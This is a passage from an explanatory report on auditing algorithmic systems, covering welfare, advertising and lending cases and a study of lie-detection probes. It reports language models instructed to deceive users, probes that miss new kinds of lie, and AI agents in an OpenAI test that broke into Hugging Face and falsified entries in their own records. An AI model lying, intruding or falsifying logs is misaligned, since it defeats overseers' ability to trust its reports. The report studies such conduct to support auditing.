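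De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted to continue testing for about another year, according to the Pulitzer Center. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in enough applications to determine whether a gap of 22 percent was real. It would also have meant another year of investigations, some of them needless, selected by a model the city could not vouch for.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping was "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. This is a strong argument for measuring bias in both. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

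The critics had objected to the project itself rather than asking for a better model. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said that its members "distrusted it from the start", though she agreed that the existing process also discriminated. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned in a letter before the pilot results that reweighting for one characteristic could leave bias against narrower groups, such as migrant women. He thought the city had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", and suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who had supported Smart Check, now rules out using AI to assess welfare applications.

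Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, regretted that the council first heard about the project in the month it was due to launch. She thinks politicians should have debated beforehand what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. Her complaint matters to auditors because the developers had to choose their own measure of fairness and then test the model against it.

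## Experiments on how much access, data and computing an auditor needs

The journalists who tested the two Dutch welfare models had Rotterdam's model itself but only totals from Amsterdam. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford have since measured how much such differences matter. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access, data and computing together. Outputs alone were enough to estimate a gap between two groups, but an auditor could not tell from them whether the developer had reported them honestly. Internal access greatly improved the detection of lies by language models, except when the lies were of a new kind.

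### A simulated auditor

A neural network calculates its answer in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the final layer produces a score. The classifiers in the first two experiments took five facts about a case and passed them through hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 numbers before giving a score and then a yes or no. With the least access, an auditor saw only the yes or no. Higher levels of access added the score, then the hidden layer nearest the output, then each earlier hidden layer in turn.

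The auditor was a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. They repeated this for many combinations of three resources: the level of access, the number of queries (or transcripts, for language models) and the number of weights in the probe, which was their measure of computing. They ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point.

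### Gaps between groups

For the first experiment, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. The probe had to estimate how differently each classifier treated two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

In the New York example, the selection rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women, so the gap is 0.10. The researchers penalised the gap when training some classifiers and rewarded it when training others, to produce a wide range of gaps.

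The probe used 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (for probes with at least 10,000 weights), and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 could hide the whole gap in the example above, so extra queries matter far more than deeper access.

This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two average outputs. The researchers found each classifier's true gap by running it on 10,000 cases and subtracting one average from the other. An auditor who can send that many queries can do the same without a probe or access to hidden layers, provided the cases resemble the people the system is used on.

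Finding the fault in the American hospital risk score required patients' medical records, so neither this test nor access to the inside of the model would have revealed it.

### False answers from the auditee

Estimating a gap from outputs also assumes that the outputs are genuine. Earlier research reviewed by Goyal and colleagues shows that an organisation can supply evidence that misleads an auditor. In their second experiment, with 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different case. They tested whether the probe could distinguish these responses from genuine ones.

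When the probe received only the yes-or-no output, its AUROC (another name for AUC) stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the score raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by another 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

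Suppose an auditor asks how a bank's model treats an applicant with large debts, and the bank reports "approved", which is the model's real answer for a different applicant. The auditor can't detect the swap from that answer alone. The numbers in an early layer of the model still reflect some of the applicant's details, so the auditor has reason for suspicion if they fit a person with few debts. Later layers combine those details into something closer to an overall score, so two very different applicants can look alike there.

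An AUROC of 0.69 is too low to accuse a bank based on one response. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. On the other hand, the developer in the experiment passed on the other case's internal values unchanged. Goyal and colleagues expect faking several layers to be harder than changing a yes to a no, but they did not test this.

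Even a long list of a model's decisions can therefore be a poor basis for an audit if it comes from the company itself. With 10,000 reported decisions, an auditor could calculate the gap precisely and still not know whether the decisions were real. The auditor would do better to run the model on a sample of the same cases, or watch someone run it, and compare the results with the list. This is ordinary re-performance and doesn't require access to the model's hidden layers. The auditor would still have to establish that the company uses the same model for its real decisions.

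### Lies by language models

The third experiment used four existing language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion weights each. The probe's training transcripts came from a public collection in which instructions told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the model's reply, but not the instructions, and classified the reply as a lie or not. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got that fact right. For example, when a user asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama, which had been instructed to deceive, replied that it was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine.

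The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and the probability of each word | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. The deeper layers added little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

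The averages hide large differences between the models. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer gave about 0.88, as did 180 with one, so an auditor could make up for a lack of internal access with more data. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer also gave 0.88, but 100 with one gave 0.98. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

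Internal values plausibly help because a confident lie can use much the same words as a true statement. But the text-only probe was also limited to a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order, and had no facts to check the replies against. A person with an atlas would have caught the lie about Bishkek immediately. The experiment therefore probably understates what an auditor can do with text alone, at least when the lies concern facts that anyone can look up.

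The researchers then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lies. In the first set, the user announced a harmful purpose and the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model picked a wrong answer to such a question, and in the third it misdescribed its own character. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the set with wrong answers, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than random guessing.

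More access sometimes made this worse. On the same wrong answers, the figure for Llama fell from 0.57 when the probe had access only to text and word probabilities to 0.49 when it had access to all the hidden layers. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training transcripts also slightly lowered the average result on new kinds of lie.

The probes had probably learned, in part, to detect the effects of an instruction to deceive, which are missing when a model lies for another reason. The results for Llama fit this explanation. The probes held up best, at 0.81, on Llama's lies about its own character, where the instructions could also tell the model to lie.

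A developer could truthfully report that its lie detector scored 0.99. Before relying on that score, an auditor would need to know which kinds of lie the developer tested the detector on, much as a hospital needs to know which patients a supplier's accuracy figure is based on. The auditor should also test the detector on kinds of lie the developer did not use to build it.

### From simulations to real audits

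The researchers trained the probes using correct answers that real auditors do not have. The probe for estimating fairness gaps was trained on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps were known, whereas an auditor usually has one model and is trying to find its gap. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers in controlled settings, who can use it to advise on how much access auditors should have.

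The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs and synthetic data. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to a system of that size. The lie experiment used full-sized language models, but only one set of test conversations.

All three experiments used probes of the same general design. Another method might do better with the same resources, so the results set a minimum for what an auditor could achieve. In the lie experiment, for instance, a simple logistic regression did about as well as the neural network when both had 3,000 transcripts. With 100 queries, some of the smallest probes in the fairness experiment had only one or two numbers in each layer, which exaggerates the benefit of a larger probe. The range for the benefit of more queries comes from the best of the 64 runs, and an auditor cannot count on getting the best run.

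### Black-box and white-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than the ability to query a model. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- *Black-box:* the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs.
- *Grey-box:* the auditor also sees some internal information, such as word probabilities or the values in hidden layers.
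- *White-box:* the auditor has the whole model, including its weights, and can retrain it.
- *Outside-the-box:* the auditor learns how the developer built and uses the system, for example from training data, documentation and internal test results.

They object to relying on queries mainly because a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input affect the output most, instead of searching by trial and error. Retraining the model on a few examples can reveal harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove.

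Queries can also show that a fault exists, but not that it is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor who finds no flattery in a thousand conversations may have asked the wrong questions. There would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter users this way if nobody could tell from its internal values whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. But the results on new kinds of lie suggest caution, because one probe may miss something that another would detect.

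Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, recommend black-box access as the minimum. It reveals little about the company's technology, works for any type of model and lets the auditor try hypothetical cases. They accept that it can be inefficient or ineffective by itself, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. Google went further while lobbying the EU in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

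The fairness experiment partly supports Google, since the probe needed almost nothing beyond outputs. But source code is a weak comparison, because a learned model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The experiment on false answers supports Casper and colleagues, and the one on lies supports them up to the first hidden layer. None of the three experiments tested white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because no probe used the weights or retrained a model. The small benefit of deeper layers is therefore weak evidence about the value of inspecting weights or retraining.

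An auditor with full access does not always need it. The journalists' tests of single attributes in Rotterdam needed only queries and realistic records.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing together for each type of audit. The company and the auditor could then negotiate, and a company that refused to reveal its model's hidden layers could offer more queries instead. More queries would be a fair substitute when measuring a gap between groups, but not when checking whether the company's reported answers are genuine, because no number of yes-or-no answers helped with that.

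### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. The risk is real, but it exists even without access to a model's internal layers. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data or imitate a model.

Casper and colleagues argue that companies can limit the risk of leaks without refusing access. Auditors could run their tests remotely on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, though this needs more research because some internal values could allow an auditor to reconstruct them. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises. They could sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, whose secrets are more dangerous than those of most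 software companies. AI companies also regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may take more secrets with them than an auditor would.

EU law also requires authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain. Cen and Alur quote passages to this effect from the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

Secrecy can still limit what the public learns. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter that set conditions for this access. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

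Privacy measures can make audit evidence less accurate. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health-care coverage. Reducing or anonymising the individual records could sharply increase the error in simple comparisons between groups. Synthetic records can also leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can hand over poor data and still claim to have cooperated.

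Giving the auditor only group totals, with a little random noise added, can protect individuals while keeping the totals fairly accurate. But the auditor then has to trust the auditee's calculation, with no individual records to check it against.

### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two. They investigated seven agreed questions, which did not include how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

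The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

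At first the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR then checked for missing records much as a financial auditor might. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

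Reading so much material took far more computing than running the small probes in the experiments. METR used AI agents for most of the analysis, with free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and found that the agents' work was often unreliable.

METR saw no sign that OpenAI had altered the records, but the agents under investigation had falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden. An honest auditee can therefore pass on false evidence unknowingly, which is a good reason to keep records where the audited system cannot change them.

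METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the investigators at OpenAI had been able to run the main model, they could have tested how it behaved in similar situations instead of relying on records it had been able to falsify.

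## Measuring outcomes over time: Meta's housing adverts and Upstart's loans

METR's investigation at OpenAI lasted six days, and most of the other audits also examined a system over a short period. Two American arrangements instead measured a learned model's results repeatedly over several years. A legal settlement required Meta to show every four months that its housing adverts were reaching a suitably mixed audience, and Meta met its targets in the published reviews for which results are known. The lending platform Upstart let an outside monitor test its loan model for unequal results, but the two ended up disagreeing over how accurate a less discriminatory model had to be.

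### The settlement over housing adverts

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advert, but Meta's software decides which of those people actually do. Adverts compete for each user's attention in an auction, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe with this formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality score

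The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If a model predicts that men are more likely to click on an advert for a flat, more men will see it, even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone in the city.

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its targeting options and delivery algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which makes the audience that sees a housing advert more like the audience eligible to see it.

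Once an advert has reached enough people, the system measures the make-up of its audience so far. It then raises the bid for some users and lowers it for others to bring the audience closer to the target. The part that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest audience measurement. It does not receive any individual's race or sex.

### How the variance measure works

The comparison starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many adverts they saw, so someone who saw 600 counts twice as much as someone who saw 300. It then compares each group's share of this weighted audience with its share of the advert's impressions (the number of times Meta displayed the advert):

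variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of | eligible share − actual share |

Take an invented advert for a flat:

| Estimated race or ethnicity | Eligible share | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 69% | 9 |
| African American | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| Hispanic | 17% | 14% | 3 |
| Other | 8% | 7% | 1 |

The differences add up to 18, and the variance is half that, 9 percent. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 9 of every 100 impressions from white users to the other groups. Meta calculates the variance for sex separately.

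The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing adverts whose variance is no higher than a given limit, so some adverts could exceed the limit. One target used a limit of 10 percent and the other a limit of 5 percent. The flat advert would count towards the first target but not the second.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed the targets in January 2023, before the first results were in. The targets rose in three steps during that year, and the last step then applied until the agreement ended. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the targets and the results for May to August 2024:

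| Adverts and measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more impressions: sex, variance ≤ 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Same adverts: sex, ≤ 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Same adverts: estimated race, ≤ 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Same adverts: estimated race, ≤ 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
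| Over 1,000 impressions: sex, ≤ 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Same adverts: sex, ≤ 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Same adverts: estimated race, ≤ 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Same adverts: estimated race, ≤ 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed all eight tests. It had also passed the first two reviews in 2023, as its vice president for civil rights reported in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Even so, in mid-2024 about one in six adverts with at least 300 impressions had a variance above 10 percent for estimated race.

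### What the reviewer checked

Every four months, Meta had to send a compliance report to the Justice Department and to Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, and the department accepted the choice. Meta supplied the impressions for every qualifying housing advert, broken down by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse recalculated each advert's variance and the coverage, and its results matched Meta's in every category.

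This is re-performance on every item in the population, against a criterion both sides had agreed beforehand. An auditor could not call a single advert with a variance of 12 percent a failure, because the agreement tolerated some adverts like it. The auditor could, however, determine whether the percentage of such adverts across the whole population met the target. New York's law on hiring tools has no comparable minimum.

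The match proves less about the data used in the calculation. Guidehouse received totals for each advert and could not trace them to individual users. To test the earlier steps, it invented 10 million users and 10,000 adverts, had Meta process them, and compared the output with its own. Meta's sampling of the eligible audience behaved like random sampling, and its race estimates closely matched Guidehouse's. These tests are good evidence that the procedure works on test data, but they cannot show that Meta supplied genuine totals for its real adverts.

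Privacy protection also made the results for individual adverts less precise. Meta adds random noise to the racial totals so that nobody can work out a person's estimated race from them. When Meta processed the same invented data 30 times, one advert's variance ranged from 3.12 to 14.07 percent. Across all adverts with at least 300 impressions, the noise changed average coverage by less than 0.6 percentage points, so the coverage figure is much more reliable than the variance of any single advert.

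The data had other gaps because Meta had sampled too few eligible users for some adverts, and many impressions of others had gone to people of unknown sex or race. To test the worst case, Guidehouse counted all the seriously affected adverts as failures and recalculated coverage. Coverage for estimated race at the 10 percent threshold fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1 percent.

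A change in which adverts were counted makes it harder to compare results over time. In 2023 the figures included only adverts that started and finished within the same four-month period. From 2024 they included every advert that finished in the period, whenever it started. A rise in coverage between the two years could partly reflect the new rule.

### An outside test with paired adverts

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as a housing advert, which switches the system on. Meta does not allow advertisers to run housing adverts without the label, so the adverts were for other products, such as hair care, golf and university courses. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

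Variance by race was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it in all 18 pairs where it was measured. In 15 of those pairs, it was below 5 percent with the system. Variance by sex was already below 5 percent in most cases without the system.

The researchers did not know the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts with the system on. This is partly circular, since those adverts' audiences will be close to their own average. But a separate estimate, based on how many people on the researchers' lists had Meta accounts, gave almost the same shares. This agreement and the large difference within each pair are convincing evidence that the system changes who sees an advert. Guidehouse could not have established this from Meta's totals alone.

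The experiment also found drawbacks that the compliance reports do not measure. With the system on, adverts reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average and cost 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-care advert, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, meaning that the audience becomes more balanced but neither group gains.

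Balance seems possible without this loss. When the researchers split the same $20 equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the adverts generally reached more people in every group than a single advert with Meta's system on. The researchers do not present this as a finished solution, because many advertisers do not know their audience's race. Meta could, however, divide the budget for them.

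Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts in 2023, but no outside target applies to those. The hair-care advert's audience was 43 to 44 percent Black when the advert was labelled as housing. It was 55 to 60 percent Black when the advert was labelled as a job or credit advert, close to the 60 to 65 percent with no label. This is only one advert, run on three audiences, but the result suggests that the binding target made a difference.

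### How an advert can pass and still exclude people

Variance combines the differences for all groups, so it can hide a severe effect on a small one. Suppose African Americans make up 10 percent of the eligible audience and none of them see the advert, while the white share rises from 60 to 70 percent. The differences add up to 20 percentage points, and the variance is half that, 10 percent. The advert would pass at the looser threshold. It would fail at 5 percent, but the settlement allowed about two in five adverts to fail that test for estimated race. An auditor could catch this by also dividing each group's actual share by its eligible share, which gives zero for African Americans in this example.

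Impression counts also include repeat views by the same person. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a perfectly balanced audience by this measure. They recommend counting the people reached instead.

The targets also give every advert the same weight, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could in theory meet them by correcting small adverts and neglecting large ones. Using a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, the researchers estimated that leaving out the largest 19 percent, about the proportion allowed to exceed 10 percent variance by race, would leave 79 percent of all impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and coverage was slightly better for adverts with over 1,000 impressions than for the wider group. The reviewer could settle the question by reporting results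 separately for the very largest adverts.

The measure covers only who Meta shows the advert to. Even if that audience is perfect, the measure does not show whether people apply, how landlords treat them when they do, or who finds a home.

### The monitor at Upstart

Upstart's model helps banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. It predicts whether applicants will default or repay early, using unconventional data such as their education as well as standard financial data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Later that year Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

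The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), let the monitor choose its own tests after consulting the parties and reviewing Upstart's data. The monitor's team, which included statisticians and data specialists, worked with the list of variables, the model's scores and records of real applicants. It published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024 but left out commercially sensitive details.

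In one set of tests, the monitor looked for close proxies, meaning variables that are useful to the model only or mainly because they reveal a trait such as an applicant's race. It found none for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they were useful. However, the monitor tested each variable separately, and a complex model can combine several harmless variables into a proxy.

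The other tests compared results between groups. For approvals, the monitor used the impact ratio, with white applicants as the comparison group for race, and investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and unlikely to be due to chance. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely rates vary), with a cut-off of 0.30. If Black applicants paid 24 percent on average and white applicants 22 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the result would be 2 / 8 = 0.25, too small to trigger an investigation.

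Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that only the approval ratio for Black applicants fell below the cut-off, in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The ratio for Hispanic applicants was favourable in early 2021 but unfavourable a year later, though still above 0.90. A single test in 2021 would have missed this change. The 2022 figures had a weaker outside check because they came from Upstart and the monitor did not repeat its full analysis for that quarter.

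The joint statement that the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024) published at the end of the monitorship says that the monitor found no pricing disparities. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), states more precisely that the monitor did find differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but that all were below the cut-off.

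The monitor did not adjust the approval ratios for creditworthiness, so a low ratio could partly reflect real differences in the risk of default. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the gap was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". The monitor agreed that such gaps are common in credit models and that a gap alone does not prove a violation, but it treated the gap as a reason to look for a better model.

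### The search for a less discriminatory model

Under the legal test the monitor applied, a lender may use a model that disadvantages a protected group only if the model serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. Many models can predict default about equally well while approving different people. Developers can look for alternatives by training many versions with different variables or settings and measuring the accuracy and approval ratios of each.

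Suppose such a search produces these results, where higher accuracy is better:

| Model | Accuracy | Approval ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.800 | 0.84 |
| Alternative A | 0.794 | 0.91 |
| Alternative B | 0.770 | 0.95 |

Alternative B is clearly less accurate. Alternative A is harder to judge because it reduces the disparity considerably but scores 0.006 lower. The monitor reasoned that nobody knows exactly how accurate a model will be on future borrowers. If the current model is likely to score anywhere between 0.790 and 0.810, then A falls within that range, and the monitor would presume that it meets the lender's needs.

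In 2022 the monitor identified a real alternative that would probably have passed this test and reduced the disparity for Black applicants. Upstart had already updated its model by then, so instead of recommending an alternative to the old one, the monitor recommended that Upstart use the same method on the current model and every later version. This was more useful for a model that changes often than an assessment of one version.

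### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including criteria for searching for alternatives, but it rejected the range, arguing that the method would reduce the accuracy of its models too much. The monitor replied that if an alternative must match the current model's score exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, and the testing would be mostly procedural. It admitted that a court might still side with Upstart.

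Both positions have some merit. Two models can have overlapping ranges even if one is consistently better. If the current model beats A by 0.006 in every sample of borrowers, the difference is real, and such small losses could add up over many updates. But if A does better in some quarters and worse in others, the lender has little reason to prefer the current model. An auditor could help resolve the dispute by testing both models on the same borrowers over several periods and converting the difference into expected losses on loans. The test would not settle how much money a lender should give up to reduce a disparity.

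The original agreement had called for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", and the parties never agreed on what that meant. Meta's settlement avoided such a dispute by setting numerical targets before anyone measured the results. The targets could be too lenient, but Meta could not later dispute whether it had met them.

Upstart also proposed its own way to reduce the disparities. According to the joint statement on Upstart's website, the company claimed this method could lead to substantial improvements, but the monitor did not validate the claim. The claim is therefore much weaker evidence than the monitor's own measurements.

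### When race is an estimate

Neither company had a record of each person's race. Meta estimates it with a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of the area where a person lives. If a user's surname and area imply a 55 percent chance of being African American, Meta counts that user as African American. Even if the probabilities are accurate, Meta will misclassify about 45 of every 100 such users. Upstart's monitor also used estimates, and it left out some groups, including Native Americans, because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

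Mistakes like these tend to make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of white applicants and 43 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86. If a fifth of the people counted in each group really belong to the other, the measured rates will be:

- White: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 43 = 48.6 percent
- Black: 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 50 = 44.4 percent

The measured ratio is 0.91, so the lender would pass the monitor's cut-off of 0.90 when it should have failed. This assumes that the mistakes in estimating race are unrelated to who gets a loan, which may be untrue if, for example, people in richer areas are both easier to approve and more often counted as white. An auditor could estimate the error by asking a sample of applicants for their race and comparing the answers with the estimates. Repeating the measurement every four months doesn't remove the error, because it is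 the same each time.

### Agreements that end

Both companies accepted this scrutiny at least partly because of outside pressure. Meta agreed to its system to settle a federal lawsuit, and Upstart had received a letter from the two advocacy groups threatening to pursue the matter. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who has brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility. Regulators can also impose such tests. A US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau document shows that in 2020 the bureau set terms requiring Upstart to test its model periodically for adverse impact and to research less discriminatory alternatives.

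A negotiated agreement covers only what the parties agree to include. Upstart's monitor did not examine the company's marketing, which affects who applies, or how it treats borrowers after they get a loan. When the monitoring ended in March 2024, the monitor and the parties jointly asked regulators to explain how lenders should find, assess and adopt less discriminatory models.

Court oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest covering the period to August 2024. In December 2023 Meta promised to post further reviews on the page where Austin had announced the system, but as of July 2026 it had not updated that page again. Neither page shows whether Meta met its targets in the last 22 months of the agreement or kept the system running afterwards. Outsiders could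 partly check whether the system is still running by repeating Imana and colleagues' paired adverts, which would cost $1,440 for all 36 pairs at $20 per advert.

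## Proposals for what an assurance file should contain

Meta's settlement specified which figures the company had to report, who would recalculate them and what counted as a pass. Few organisations have such an agreement, so their auditors must decide what evidence to ask for. Since 2024, researchers have published several general proposals. Together with existing rules for banks and EU companies, these give a fair idea of what belongs in an assurance file, the collection of evidence behind an auditor's conclusion about one system. Most of the proposals have had little or no use in real audits, and none defines how well a system must perform to pass.

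### Published criteria

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) offers the proposal closest to financial auditing. In a "criterion audit", an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of conditions derived from a law or standard. The company submits documents for each condition, and the auditor forms a provisional view. The auditor then verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation, and publishes the result for each condition and an overall verdict.

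Lam and colleagues, who are affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, have used this method for New York's bias audits. Of the 14 conditions they list for that law, eight concern the impact ratios, and the other six require the company to put someone in charge of bias risks and to assess those risks. The company must also justify which outcome it counts as a selection. This explanation would have helped readers of the plagiarism-detection audits, where "selected" candidates were apparently those suspected of cheating.

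Lam and colleagues prefer a version in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. They argue that auditors who run their own tests may be unable to judge them impartially, though they accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pragmatic auditing* that checking a system against its developers' own definition of quality cannot reveal what the developers overlooked. They want auditors to be able to design their own tests, and tried their procedure in two pilots with real organisations.

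The case of the American hospital risk score supports Benbouzid and colleagues, because its developer's test of predicted costs was sound but still missed the fault. A second auditor could review the first one's tests, which would largely resolve the concern about impartiality. Comparing audits that use different tests is a harder problem, so the best arrangement is probably for auditors to run a common set of tests and add some of their own.

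### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
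| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Complete models and all relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus unannounced inspections and hardware tests | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

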